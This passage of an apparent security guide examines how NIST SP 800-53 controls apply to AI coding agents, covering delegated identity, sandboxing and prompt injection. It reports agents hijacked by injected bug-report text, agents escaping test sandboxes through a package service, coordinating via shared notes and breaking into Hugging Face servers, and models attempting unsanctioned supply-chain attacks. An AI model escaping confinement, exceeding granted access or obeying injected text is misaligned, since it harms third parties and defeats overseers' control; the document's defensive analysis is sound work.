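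Alternatively, the agency can give each agent its own identity and have a named person delegate limited authority to it. The NIST post favors giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them, so that the log can record which agent acted and for whom. This arrangement takes the most work to set up, and every connected system has to accept the agent's credentials, which an old code server may not do.

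An agency could claim to treat its agents as privileged users under any of these arrangements, but only a separate identity for each agent lets an auditor distinguish its account from those of its developer and other agents.

### One delegated request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to replace an outdated library in the payroll code and open a merge request, a proposal to add the change to the main version. Two standards provide most of what is needed to identify the agent and limit its access. OAuth lets a program obtain limited access without the user's password. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives a running program an identity that it can prove cryptographically.

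The developer first logs in to the agency's identity provider with a smart card and a PIN. The provider issues a token, a short signed statement that the developer has logged in.

The runtime also has to prove its identity. On a server with SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, a local service inspects the process and checks, for example, which software image it started from. The service then compares the result with entries that administrators registered in advance. If they match, it issues a certificate with the agent's identifier, so nobody has to store a password for the agent in a file. The certificate expires after an hour by default.

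The runtime then exchanges the developer's token for a narrower one through an authorization server. Under RFC 8693, the OAuth extension for such exchanges, the request can also include a token for the agent. If the agency's policy is cautious, the server grants only the permissions that the developer and the agent share. If the developer can write to forty repositories and the agent's role covers three, the new token can cover only repositories in both sets. This task needs only the payroll repository. The token names the developer as the subject and the agent as the actor. It works only on the code server and might expire in ten minutes.

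When the agent finishes its edits, the runtime sends them to the code server with the token attached. The token does not need to be in the model's input, which is an advantage because anything there can end up in the model's output. The server checks the token's signature, expiry date and permissions. If the agency also uses an extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, the runtime signs each request with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The server then opens the merge request and writes a log entry that names both the developer and the agent.

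In September, NIST (2026) published the final version of its guidelines on protecting such tokens from misuse. The guidelines advise agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

SPIFFE therefore identifies the calling program, while OAuth establishes whom it acts for and within what limits. An ISSO should still ask for a sample log entry, because RFC 8693 permits impersonation as well as delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the developer, so the server can't detect that an agent is involved. A security plan that lists only "OAuth token exchange" could mean either. The SPIFFE certificate identifies the runtime but not the model, so a vendor could replace a hosted model without any visible change to the agent's certificate.

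NHIMG, a group that covers non-human identities, points out that when an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, which calls a third, it can become harder to trace who is acting and who is accountable. Under RFC 8693, a token can list the earlier actors, but servers must ignore them when deciding on access, so the list only helps someone reading the log later.

An agent that starts on a schedule has no user login to exchange for a token, so it gets a token in its own name. The person responsible for the agent appears only in the agency's register of agents. An investigator who needs to know who answers for the agent's changes therefore has to rely on that register being up to date.

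### Account management and least privilege

Account management (AC-2) works for agents with few changes. It requires the agency to define which types of accounts it allows, assign managers to them, approve new accounts, review existing ones and disable those that nobody needs. NIST lists service accounts among its examples of account types. The agency does need a different trigger for closing an agent's account, because AC-2 ties closure to termination and transfer, which the personnel office records for employees but not for agents. The obvious trigger is the departure of the person who delegated authority to the agent, after which the account should close unless someone else takes over the agent.

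Another difficulty is that a team may start hundreds of agent sessions in a day, and a reviewer who has to approve an account for each will soon stop reading the requests. It is more practical to keep one account for each agent role and give each session its own identifier in the log. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise this choice in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems with commercial products. They ask whether the details in an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task.

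Least privilege (AC-6) explicitly covers processes that act for users, but it is hard to apply to a coding agent because nobody knows beforehand which files and services a bug will involve. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege when an agent's actions are not fully predictable. One workable answer is to give the agent few privileges at first and grant more during the task. However, each grant needs a rule or a person to decide on it, and people who get too many requests tend to approve them all.

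AC-6(2), one of several AC-6 enhancements on privileged accounts, requires people with security powers to use an ordinary account for their other work. An agent can similarly use one token for editing code and another for changing the build server's settings. But an administrator switches accounts deliberately, whereas a runtime that can fetch either token will fetch whichever one the model's next command requires. The separation protects the agency only if something outside the agent controls when the stronger token is available.

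AC-6(9) requires a log of privileged functions, but that log can leave out important changes made by any programmer, human or agent. Privileged functions include changing an access rule but not normally editing a text file, even when the file is a build script that the server will later run under its own more powerful account. An ISSO can fix this by adding changes to build scripts, deployment settings and the agent's instruction files to the list of functions to log.

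### Authentication, session limits and signed rules

A delegated token ties the agent to its developer, as the control on identifying users (IA-2) requires. The enhancements that require multifactor authentication are harder to meet. They call for at least two of three kinds of evidence at login: something the user knows, something the user has, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. An agent has no physical traits, and any secret it uses is a string stored on a machine. If its password and its key are on the same disk, an intruder who gets one will probably get the other. *Identification and Authentication*, from FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, also requires multifactor login to resist phishing, the use of fake messages or sites to obtain credentials.

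The usual solution is for the developer to complete the multifactor login and the agent to use the resulting access. This formally satisfies the control, but it proves only that the right person was present at login. An agent working in the developer's own session may make thousands of requests after one tap on a security key.

A better division is to use tokens for routine work and reserve the most dangerous actions for a person. npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, lets developers create tokens that bypass the second login factor, which is convenient for automated jobs. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), those tokens can no longer create other tokens, change a package's maintainers or manage team membership, and someone must now answer an interactive challenge before taking these actions. If an agent leaks such a token, a thief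 can still do harm with it but can't use it to take over the whole account.

IA-9 fits agents better. It requires services and applications to identify themselves before they communicate with users, devices or other services. SPIFFE certificates are one way to comply. Because the control never mentions a person, an ISSO can apply it to an agent as written.

Session limits are designed for people who leave their desks. AC-2(5) requires users to log out when they expect to be inactive for some time, and NIST explains that this takes physical action. An agent is rarely inactive, and developers often use one because it can work unattended. AC-12 ends sessions automatically but exempts processes that a user deliberately created to continue afterward, and an agent left running overnight appears to fit that exception exactly. Limiting the lifetime of the agent's token serves the same purpose as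 a session limit and doesn't depend on anyone being present.

The non-repudiation control, AU-10, requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. Signed requests can prove that the agent opened a merge request, but not that the developer wanted it to. A developer who claims to have asked for a new library and never for a new administrator may be right, even though the log shows a valid delegation. To settle such a dispute, the agency has to keep the developer's original request and the transcript along with the signature.

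Individuals also have to sign rules of behavior (PL-4). As with access agreements, the developer has to sign for the agent. NIST suggests separate rules for privileged and general users, and an agency could write another set for people who run agents, including a ban on giving their own passwords to an agent. Those people also have to take the role-based training in the agent's place.

NIST's baselines, which myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists control by control, put this model at a disadvantage. Several of the controls that best suit an agent are not in any baseline, while every system must have some controls that assume a human.

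| Control | Lowest baseline that includes it | Use for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Low | Works if the agency ties closure to the responsible person |
| IA-2(1), multifactor login to privileged accounts | Low | Only the developer can comply |
| PL-4, rules of behavior | Low | Only the developer can comply |
| AC-2(5), inactivity logout | Moderate | Of little use |
| AC-6, least privilege | Moderate | Works, although needs are hard to predict |
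| AU-10, non-repudiation | High | Proves which process acted, but not what the developer wanted |
| AC-2(9), restrictions on shared accounts | None | Works |
| AC-6(8), privilege levels for code execution | None | Works |
| IA-9, service authentication | None | Works |

An ISSO who follows the moderate baseline exactly could therefore produce a compliant plan that does not require the agent to authenticate as itself. The ISSO can add the missing controls through tailoring, but only if someone notices that they are missing.

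### The confused deputy

All of these controls can work as intended while the agent does what an attacker wants. Norm Hardy described the basic problem in a 1988 article about a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used authority it had been given for one purpose to serve someone who lacked that authority.

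A coding agent is much easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler. Hardy's user had to find one badly designed option, while an agent accepts requests in ordinary language, and any text it reads may contain a request. If a hidden instruction in a library's documentation makes the agent copy a secret into a public merge request, the log accurately records an authenticated agent with a valid token doing something its role permits. The log also names the developer who delegated the authority, so better identity records can make an investigator more confident in blaming the wrong person.

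AC-6(8) comes closest to addressing this. It stops specified software from running with more privileges than the user who invokes it, because NIST recognizes that users might otherwise gain privileges indirectly. That would have protected the billing file. It also helps when outsiders can start an agent, since the agent should then have no more authority than they do. It doesn't help when the developer starts the agent and the attacker supplies some of the text it reads, because the agent then has the same privileges as a fully authorized user.

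### The compromise of Cline in February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an automated GitHub job that had Anthropic's Claude read and respond to new bug reports. The job exposed Cline to attack because anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing a report, and Claude had access to a shell.

In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a report's title could make Claude run an outsider's code. Claude followed the instructions every time Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository. By running code this way, an attacker could reach the tokens Cline used to publish its software.

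Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that the job running the triage agent could only read the code and write to bug reports. But it shared a store of reusable build files with another job, which published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who tampered with those files could run code inside the nightly job, which held the publishing tokens. Khan explains that these tokens could also publish production releases, so the separation between test and production releases gave no protection. An assessor who checked AC-6 by reading the triage agent's permissions might well have passed the agent.

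Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and followed up three times, but received no substantive answer and published it on February 9. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But it deleted the wrong npm token, and the page it used to check the result showed no active tokens because that page omitted the exposed one. On February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, on users' computers.

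The damage was small. According to OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the attacker left Cline's own program unchanged, OpenClaw was not malicious, and the release was available for about eight hours. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that an outside monitoring service flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. How the attacker got the token remains uncertain. Khan considers the triage agent the most obvious way in and found suspicious failures in the nightly job from January 31 to February 3, but this evidence is inconclusive.

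The case partly supports the privileged-user model, because ordinary account management would have prevented the release. The attacker depended on a long-lived token that Cline believed it had revoked. Cline has since switched its npm publishing to short-lived credentials tied to a particular automated job, so a token stolen today would be useless a week later. But a malicious change that gets into the main version will still be published under a valid credential, as Optimism, a software project that made the same switch, acknowledges. Code that an attacker ran inside the publishing job could presumably also use that job's credential.

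The case also shows how an audit can rely on the wrong evidence. On February 11, Cline told Khan that it had reviewed every release since December and that authorized accounts had published all the npm versions. But the suspected crime was theft of an authorized account's token, and a release published with a stolen token would also appear to come from an authorized account. Cline had also compared the 41 npm versions with its source code, which was a much better test because it could reveal a tampered release regardless of which account published it. An AO should likewise want a platform with coding agents to compare what the agent produced with what someone asked for, in addition to providing a list of valid logins.

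### NIST's concept paper and the "digital birth certificate"

The NCCoE's concept paper, published on February 5, 2026, twelve days before the unauthorized Cline release, proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. It asks which details an agent's identity must include and whether to tie that identity to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries. It also asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to link the agent to the human it acts for. Its questions on logging go further than AU-10 because they cover records of an agent's *intent* as well as its actions, and a model's own explanations are weak evidence of intent.

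Software development and deployment is one of the three use cases under consideration. The project would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. That is a sensible start, but a federal team that maintains open-source software may receive merge requests from such agents.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says that a summary of the comments is available and that the center now accepts feedback continuously. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies must now use for AI.) The August post also drew on the comments, and NIST followed it in October with a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. Until it does, an ISSO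 has the standards but no official example of how to combine them for a coding agent.

Intelligence agencies also need to recognize one another's AI agents. Douglas Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified identity system for doing this across agencies. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) describes the emerging requirement as a "digital birth certificate" for people, devices and AI agents. Cossa's office planned to begin testing identity tools in operational environments that fall.

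A birth certificate records facts that do not change, which for an agent might be its developer, version and the agency that owns it. Another agency would need those facts before giving the agent access. But the access it should get depends on its current task and who delegated that task, so the certificate would have to be used with short-lived tokens like the one in the payroll example.

Cossa also said that agentic AI had upended zero trust, an approach to security in which a network checks each request wherever it comes from. In this account, agencies used to grant as little access as possible and now give an agent everything it needs to work independently. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because giving an agent everything it needs and nothing else is still least privilege. The hard part is finding out what the agent needs before it starts.

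### Whose instructions the agent is following

Even a perfect identity system would not show whose instructions an agent is following. A birth certificate for the triage agent in the Cline case could have listed its model, owner and permissions accurately, and the agent would still have obeyed the instructions in the title of a bug report. A reader's comment under NIST's August post makes the objection that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

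The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes making verified safe behavior part of an agent's identity, so an agent would need a certificate of good behavior before acting in sensitive contexts. The certificate would give an AO some evidence about the model, but with the same weaknesses as the developer's own tests. It would not show whether the text an agent reads during its work came from the developer or from a stranger.

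Supporters of the identity approach can reply that they never promised to detect hijacking. A separate identity with narrow, short-lived permissions limits what a hijacked agent can do, and it lets the agency shut down one agent without locking out its developer. These substantial benefits are missing when an agent works in a developer's own session. But supporters who reply this way concede that authorization controls which actions an agent may take and doesn't address why it takes them.

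To address this gap, the concept paper proposes tracking where an agent's prompts and data come from, so that a system can consider their origin when deciding whether to allow an action. An agency could, for example, withdraw an agent's right to publish software for the rest of a session once the agent has read a public bug report. An attacker's instructions might still reach the model, but the publishing token would no longer be available. For this to work, the agency has to enforce the rule outside the agent, and the agent must have no other route to the token, such as the shared build files in the Cline case. An account can't rule out other routes, so the agency also has to confine the process itself.

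## What happens if the agent is treated as untrusted software?

An ISSO who confines the process assumes that the agent may do harm at any time, through a mistake, a hidden instruction or an aim of its own, and limits how far that harm can spread. Nobody has to judge the agent's character or work out whose instructions it followed. Agencies already handle downloaded programs and email attachments in much the same way.

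If the agent is treated as untrusted software, the agency needs different safeguards for the running agent and the code it writes. The running agent, which consists of the runtime and every command it starts, exists for one session. The agency can keep it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The code the agent writes may run for years on other machines and under other accounts, where the sandbox no longer applies, so the agency has to check it before using it. A US defense rule that classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" is based on the same idea. SP 800-53 has controls for both the running agent and its code, although its baselines omit some of the most useful ones.

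| Control | Object | Lowest baseline | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-39, process isolation | Agent | Low | Give each running process a separate execution domain |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Agent | Low | Monitor and control traffic at the system's outer edge and at key points inside |
| AC-4, information flow | Agent | Moderate | Let information move only as approved rules allow |
| CM-7(5), authorized software | Agent | Moderate | Run only programs on an approved list |
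| CM-7(6), confined environments | Agent | None | Confine specified user-installed software and limit its privileges |
| SI-10, input validation | Agent | Moderate | Check that inputs are valid |
| SA-11, developer testing | Code | Moderate | Have the developer test the system, keep the evidence and fix the flaws |
| SI-7, integrity | Code | Moderate | Detect unauthorized changes to software and information |
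| SR-4, provenance | Code | None | Record where components came from and who changed them |

### Confining the running agent

Process isolation (SC-39) requires much less than a sandbox. NIST's discussion describes giving each process its own region of memory, which every mainstream operating system already does, so an ordinary laptop meets the control. An agent on that laptop can still read every file and start every program that the developer's account can, because it runs with that account's permissions.

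Real confinement requires a container or a virtual machine. A container gives a program its own view of the files and network, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let the program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program that takes over that kernel still has to defeat the software that separates the virtual machine from the real one. A micro virtual machine is a stripped-down version that starts quickly enough to give each session a new one.

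The catalog provides for such environments in two enhancements to CM-7, the control that limits a system to the functions it needs. CM-7(6) applies to whatever user-installed software the agency specifies, so an ISSO can name the agent. CM-7(7) covers code that comes with little or no warranty or without its source, and it requires explicit approval as well as confinement. Because it refers to "binary or machine-executable code", someone could argue that it doesn't cover shell scripts, which would exempt much of what an agent runs. The security plan should therefore state that scripts are covered.

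Boundary protection (SC-7) determines which connections the sandbox can make. An agent replacing a library in the payroll code needs to reach the code server and a package source, and SC-7(5), an enhancement in the moderate baseline, denies all other connections by default. Information flow enforcement (AC-4) governs what may travel over the allowed connections. The agent may download a library from the package source, but it should not send payroll code there. This is harder to enforce than it looks because requests also carry information. An agent could put a password in the name of a requested package, and a filter that checks only the destination would let the request through.

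AC-6(8) bars specified software from running with more privileges than its user has. An agent could gain such privileges through a helper program. Some container tools depend on a background service with administrator rights, and an agent that can send commands to that service has those rights in practice.

### Checking the code the agent produces

Developer testing (SA-11) works on an agent's code with little adjustment, since a test gives the same result whoever wrote the code. The agent can write and run the tests, but the team or contractor that uses it remains the developer and is responsible for the test evidence. If one agent writes both the code and the tests, a misreading of the task will probably appear in both, and the tests will pass despite the error. The ISSO can add enhancements for static analysis, in which a program searches code for known kinds of flaw, and for independent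 verification of the test evidence.

There is little evidence on how often agents write insecure code. Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by asking it to fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. The agent scored 59.8% on whether the code worked and 19.0% on whether it was secure. Endor Labs sells software security tools, so it has an interest in such results, and fixing vulnerabilities is not typical of everyday coding. Still, the gap suggests that many insecure changes will pass tests of whether a program works.

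Integrity checks (SI-7) usually compare a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, with a recorded value. They detect unauthorized changes, but not harmful changes that the agent had permission to make. Once someone merges a change that contains a backdoor, the compromised file's hash becomes the recorded value, and the file passes later checks. The checks are more useful for files that the agent should never change, such as build scripts, existing tests and its own instruction files.

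The supply chain family (SR) applies to a coding agent in two ways. The agent is a product with a supplier, and it also selects other products. A request to fix one bug may add three new libraries that nobody at the agency has evaluated. Models sometimes invent the name of a library, and an attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it. Under SR-4, the agency can record which model version produced a change, who requested it and which packages it used. It can also send every new library through the same approval process as one proposed by a person.

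The agent may also attack the supply chain itself. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A month later AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during one of AISI's tests. Checks on the finished code apply equally to deliberate attacks and mistakes, so the accreditor doesn't have to decide which is more likely.

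### An approved program that behaves differently on Tuesday

CM-7(5) relies on a list of approved programs, which the agency can identify by hash or by the publisher's signature. The method depends on an unchanged program behaving as it did when it was approved. But a coding agent can repair a test on Monday and search the disk for passwords on Tuesday, after reading a bug report that contains malicious instructions, while its runtime keeps the same hash. A vendor can also update a hosted model without changing any file on the approved list.

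Approving an ordinary programming language creates a similar problem, since an agency that approves Python has in a sense approved every Python script. But someone can inspect a script and record its hash before it runs. An agent writes its commands during the session, so no one can inspect them in advance.

Approving individual commands gives limited protection. A cautious list for the payroll agent might permit only reading files, editing them and running the tests. But the test command runs whatever is in the test files, so if the agent can edit those files, or the code they call, it can run anything. A list of approved commands can prevent accidents, but the agency still needs the sandbox to contain an attack.

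### Data that can also be a command

Input validation (SI-10) works best when the expected format of the input is known. A date field, for example, can reject anything that isn't a date. For free text, NIST's enhancement on preventing injection (SI-10(6)) suggests interfaces that keep commands and data apart. A program can send a database a fixed command and pass the user's text separately, so the database stores the text as a value even if it looks like a command.

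Language models have no equivalent interface, because instructions and data reach them in one stream. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this lack of separation as a new form of an old security problem.

Cleaner separation would solve only part of the problem, because a coding agent is supposed to follow some of the instructions it finds. A repository's README may tell contributors to run a setup script before the tests, and a developer would want the agent to do so. A rule about format can't distinguish that instruction from an attacker's instruction to run a different script. The agent has to judge whether the instruction serves the developer's request, and a competent attacker will make a malicious instruction look as if it does.

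SI-10 still has some use. A filter can remove invisible characters. SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources, which could mean keeping public bug reports away from any agent that can publish software. Neither measure helps when the malicious text is in a library the agent has to read.

### How often prompt injection works

In developers' own tests from 2026, attacks on coding agents had low success rates. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the model, and allowed 200 attempts per scenario. In coding tasks the success rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card, in which Anthropic reports the model's test results. The security firm Gray Swan runs a more general test that gives attackers 15 attempts. The Decoder reports success rates on this test of 2.0% against Opus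 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

A single good attack can succeed far more often. In August, Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code with Opus 5, which Rehberger says works 80% of the time. The agent was running in auto mode, which Anthropic had recently made the default and relies on heavily to protect users from prompt injection. In a few cases, auto mode stopped the agent from halting the harmful code.

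The two kinds of figure are compatible because a rate such as 0.41% averages over many attacks, most of which fail, while 80% is how often one successful attack works when repeated. Attackers can discard failed attacks and reuse successful ones, so an accreditor should give the 80% figure more weight than the low average alone would justify.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025, built by several developers. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents, with malicious text in places such as code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the agent's conversation before writing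 their attacks, which few real attackers can do. However, most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user, so a developer who read only that answer would not have noticed the attack.

All 13 models failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks developed against the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. An agency that picks a weaker model for its coding agent is therefore also exposed to attacks developed against more robust models.

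A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection when an attacker can keep trying for free. If each malicious bug report had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who filed 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists a trick once will often resist it again. CAISI's earlier experiments show both effects. When its staff repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, the average would have risen to almost 100%.

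Those experiments, which CAISI published in January 2025, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks that testers designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. These rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the gap between them is still a good reason to distrust a low score on attacks that the model's developer already knows.

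An agent's resistance to attack also depends on where it operates. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. On a graphical interface without additional safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. An ISSO should therefore ask for results from a setting like the agency's own. If developers also let the agent use a web browser, its coding score no longer applies to the system the AO is authorizing.

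### What a useful agent needs from outside

Removing an agent's network connection and credentials limits the harm a malicious instruction can cause, but it also prevents the agent from doing much of its job. The agent may need packages to build the program, a database password to run the tests and a token to submit its changes. If a vendor hosts the model, the runtime has to send the vendor the contents of each file the model reads. Applying AC-4 and SC-7 strictly would block the agent's normal operation, so the security plan has to make exceptions.

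The agency can make those exceptions narrower. It can give the agent invented test data and a password that works only on a test database. A separate program outside the sandbox can hold the token for the code server and attach it to approved requests, so the agent can use the token but not read it. Delegated credentials that expire quickly limit the damage if they leak.

An agent can learn a good deal even from a sandbox without obvious secrets. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the intruder in the Cline case installed on users' computers, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organization was running it, who one of the operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place. A hijacked coding agent could find similar details in an agency's sandbox and send them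 out through any connection the plan permits.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through one of these permitted connections. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents being tested worked in sandboxes with a shell and other programming tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the damage. The company had switched off the safeguards it applies to its public products to measure the models' full abilities.

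The sandboxes could not contact the internet directly. They got software packages from an internal service, which had internet access to download them. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and then tried to connect to the internet. When the network controls blocked it, the agent exploited flaws in the package service and reached the internet through that. Testing SC-7 with only direct connections would not have revealed this route.

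From there the agents looked for answers to their test questions on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found user credentials exposed online and used them, along with previously unknown flaws in the company's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers between July 11 and 13. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

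The agents were supposed to work separately, but many sandboxes used the same credential for the package service. Starting in May, agents left notes for one another on that service, at first without exploiting any flaw. They shared credentials and attack methods. Cline's shared build files similarly connected two jobs that were supposed to be separate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test another internal model found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

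OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. After the package service failed on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents found another way out the next day.

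An accreditor should not treat this test as typical of a coding agent's work, because the task was to attack software, some of the questions may have been impossible, and the models ran without their usual protections. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and runtime could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. But one of the earliest signs of this behavior came from office work. In May, an agent completing a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked files because its sandbox had no internet access, so it tried to break into the package service to get them. A coding agent that can't download a library faces much the same obstacle.

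*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like those from OpenAI, reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most of that summer's cases, the models got in by basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials. Ordinary precautions are therefore worth taking, even though they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which exploited previously unknown flaws.

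### The Zero Energy cyber range

It is hard to judge from the OpenAI incident how well a deliberately secured network would hold, because the incident involved weaknesses that nobody had planned for. AISI tested this in November with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that, unlike earlier ranges, had no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help.

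*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate administrative zones. Its defenses included a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and security software on individual machines. The models started with a computer on the network but no login. Their one objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone. They worked out new techniques and built or repaired their own tools.

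*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an agency can't assume that its development platform is too unimportant for anyone to attack this way.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and, for technical reasons, some Windows protections. The machines lacked patches from September onward, and nobody was defending the network. A router error also let the models reach internal systems directly, when they should have had to break in first. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this put the models roughly in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold, and that the test can't show whether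 they would have escaped detection.

The router error makes the result weaker evidence about breaking in from outside, but more relevant to an accreditor, because a coding agent already has a foothold once the agency installs it. The test measured what a model can do when told to attack, not how likely a coding agent is to try. To attack, the agent would have to obey a hidden instruction despite its safeguards or, like the spreadsheet agent, look for a way around an obstacle.

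Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". An AO may therefore no longer be able to rely on a judgment from early 2026 that a container was strong enough.

### How strong the sandbox must be

Both cases suggest that an agency should count every service the sandbox can reach as part of the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI's package service was there to make installing software convenient, but in practice it was the boundary with the internet. An agency could instead keep approved packages in a read-only store with no internet access, and have a separate process import new ones. Developers would sometimes have to wait for a library, but an agent that took over the store would still have no route to the internet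 through it.

A shared kernel is a poor main barrier against the most capable models. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in operating systems and browsers on its own. After the July incident, OpenAI required a micro virtual machine for every workload in the affected research environment and, at first, blocked all outbound network access. An agency can partly meet that standard by giving each session its own machine and credentials and destroying both afterward, so that nothing carries over to the next session.

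The failure of one layer must also not disable another. In its technical report, OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective. If the same administrator account manages both the sandbox and the firewall around it, an agent that steals that account can disable both. The firewall should therefore accept no commands from anything the agent can reach.

Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on it in time. OpenAI concluded that if its monitors of the models' written reasoning had been running during the test, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, responders now have to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An ISSO could put a similar rule in the security plan, so that the person on call doesn't have to decide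 during an attack whether stopping an agent is justified.

A weaker model does not necessarily justify a weaker sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on AISI's range, yet agents using it, with access to methods that other agents had shared, reproduced an attack on Hugging Face and copied private data there. In an agency, an attacker could use prompt injection to give a coding agent a method that it could never have discovered itself but might be able to carry out. For evidence about the sandbox itself, an assessor could use AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, published in March 2026, which tests whether agents can break out of containers.

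Isolation still helped considerably in these cases. OpenAI's block on direct connections held, which forced the agents to find a flaw in another service. On Modal, a cloud platform, one agent took full control of a customer's container, but Modal says the agent did not compromise the isolation around the container. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, found that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top tier. Most coding agents that read a hidden instruction will also be much less skilled or persistent than the agents in these tests, so a blocked connection will often stop them from stealing a password.

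A sandbox does not protect the files the agent is allowed to change. When the payroll agent submits its merge request, the code leaves the sandbox through an approved connection, with a valid token and passing tests. If the change contains a subtle flaw that those tests do not cover, the remaining safeguard is whoever decides whether to merge it.

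## Can human approval make up for the controls that fail?

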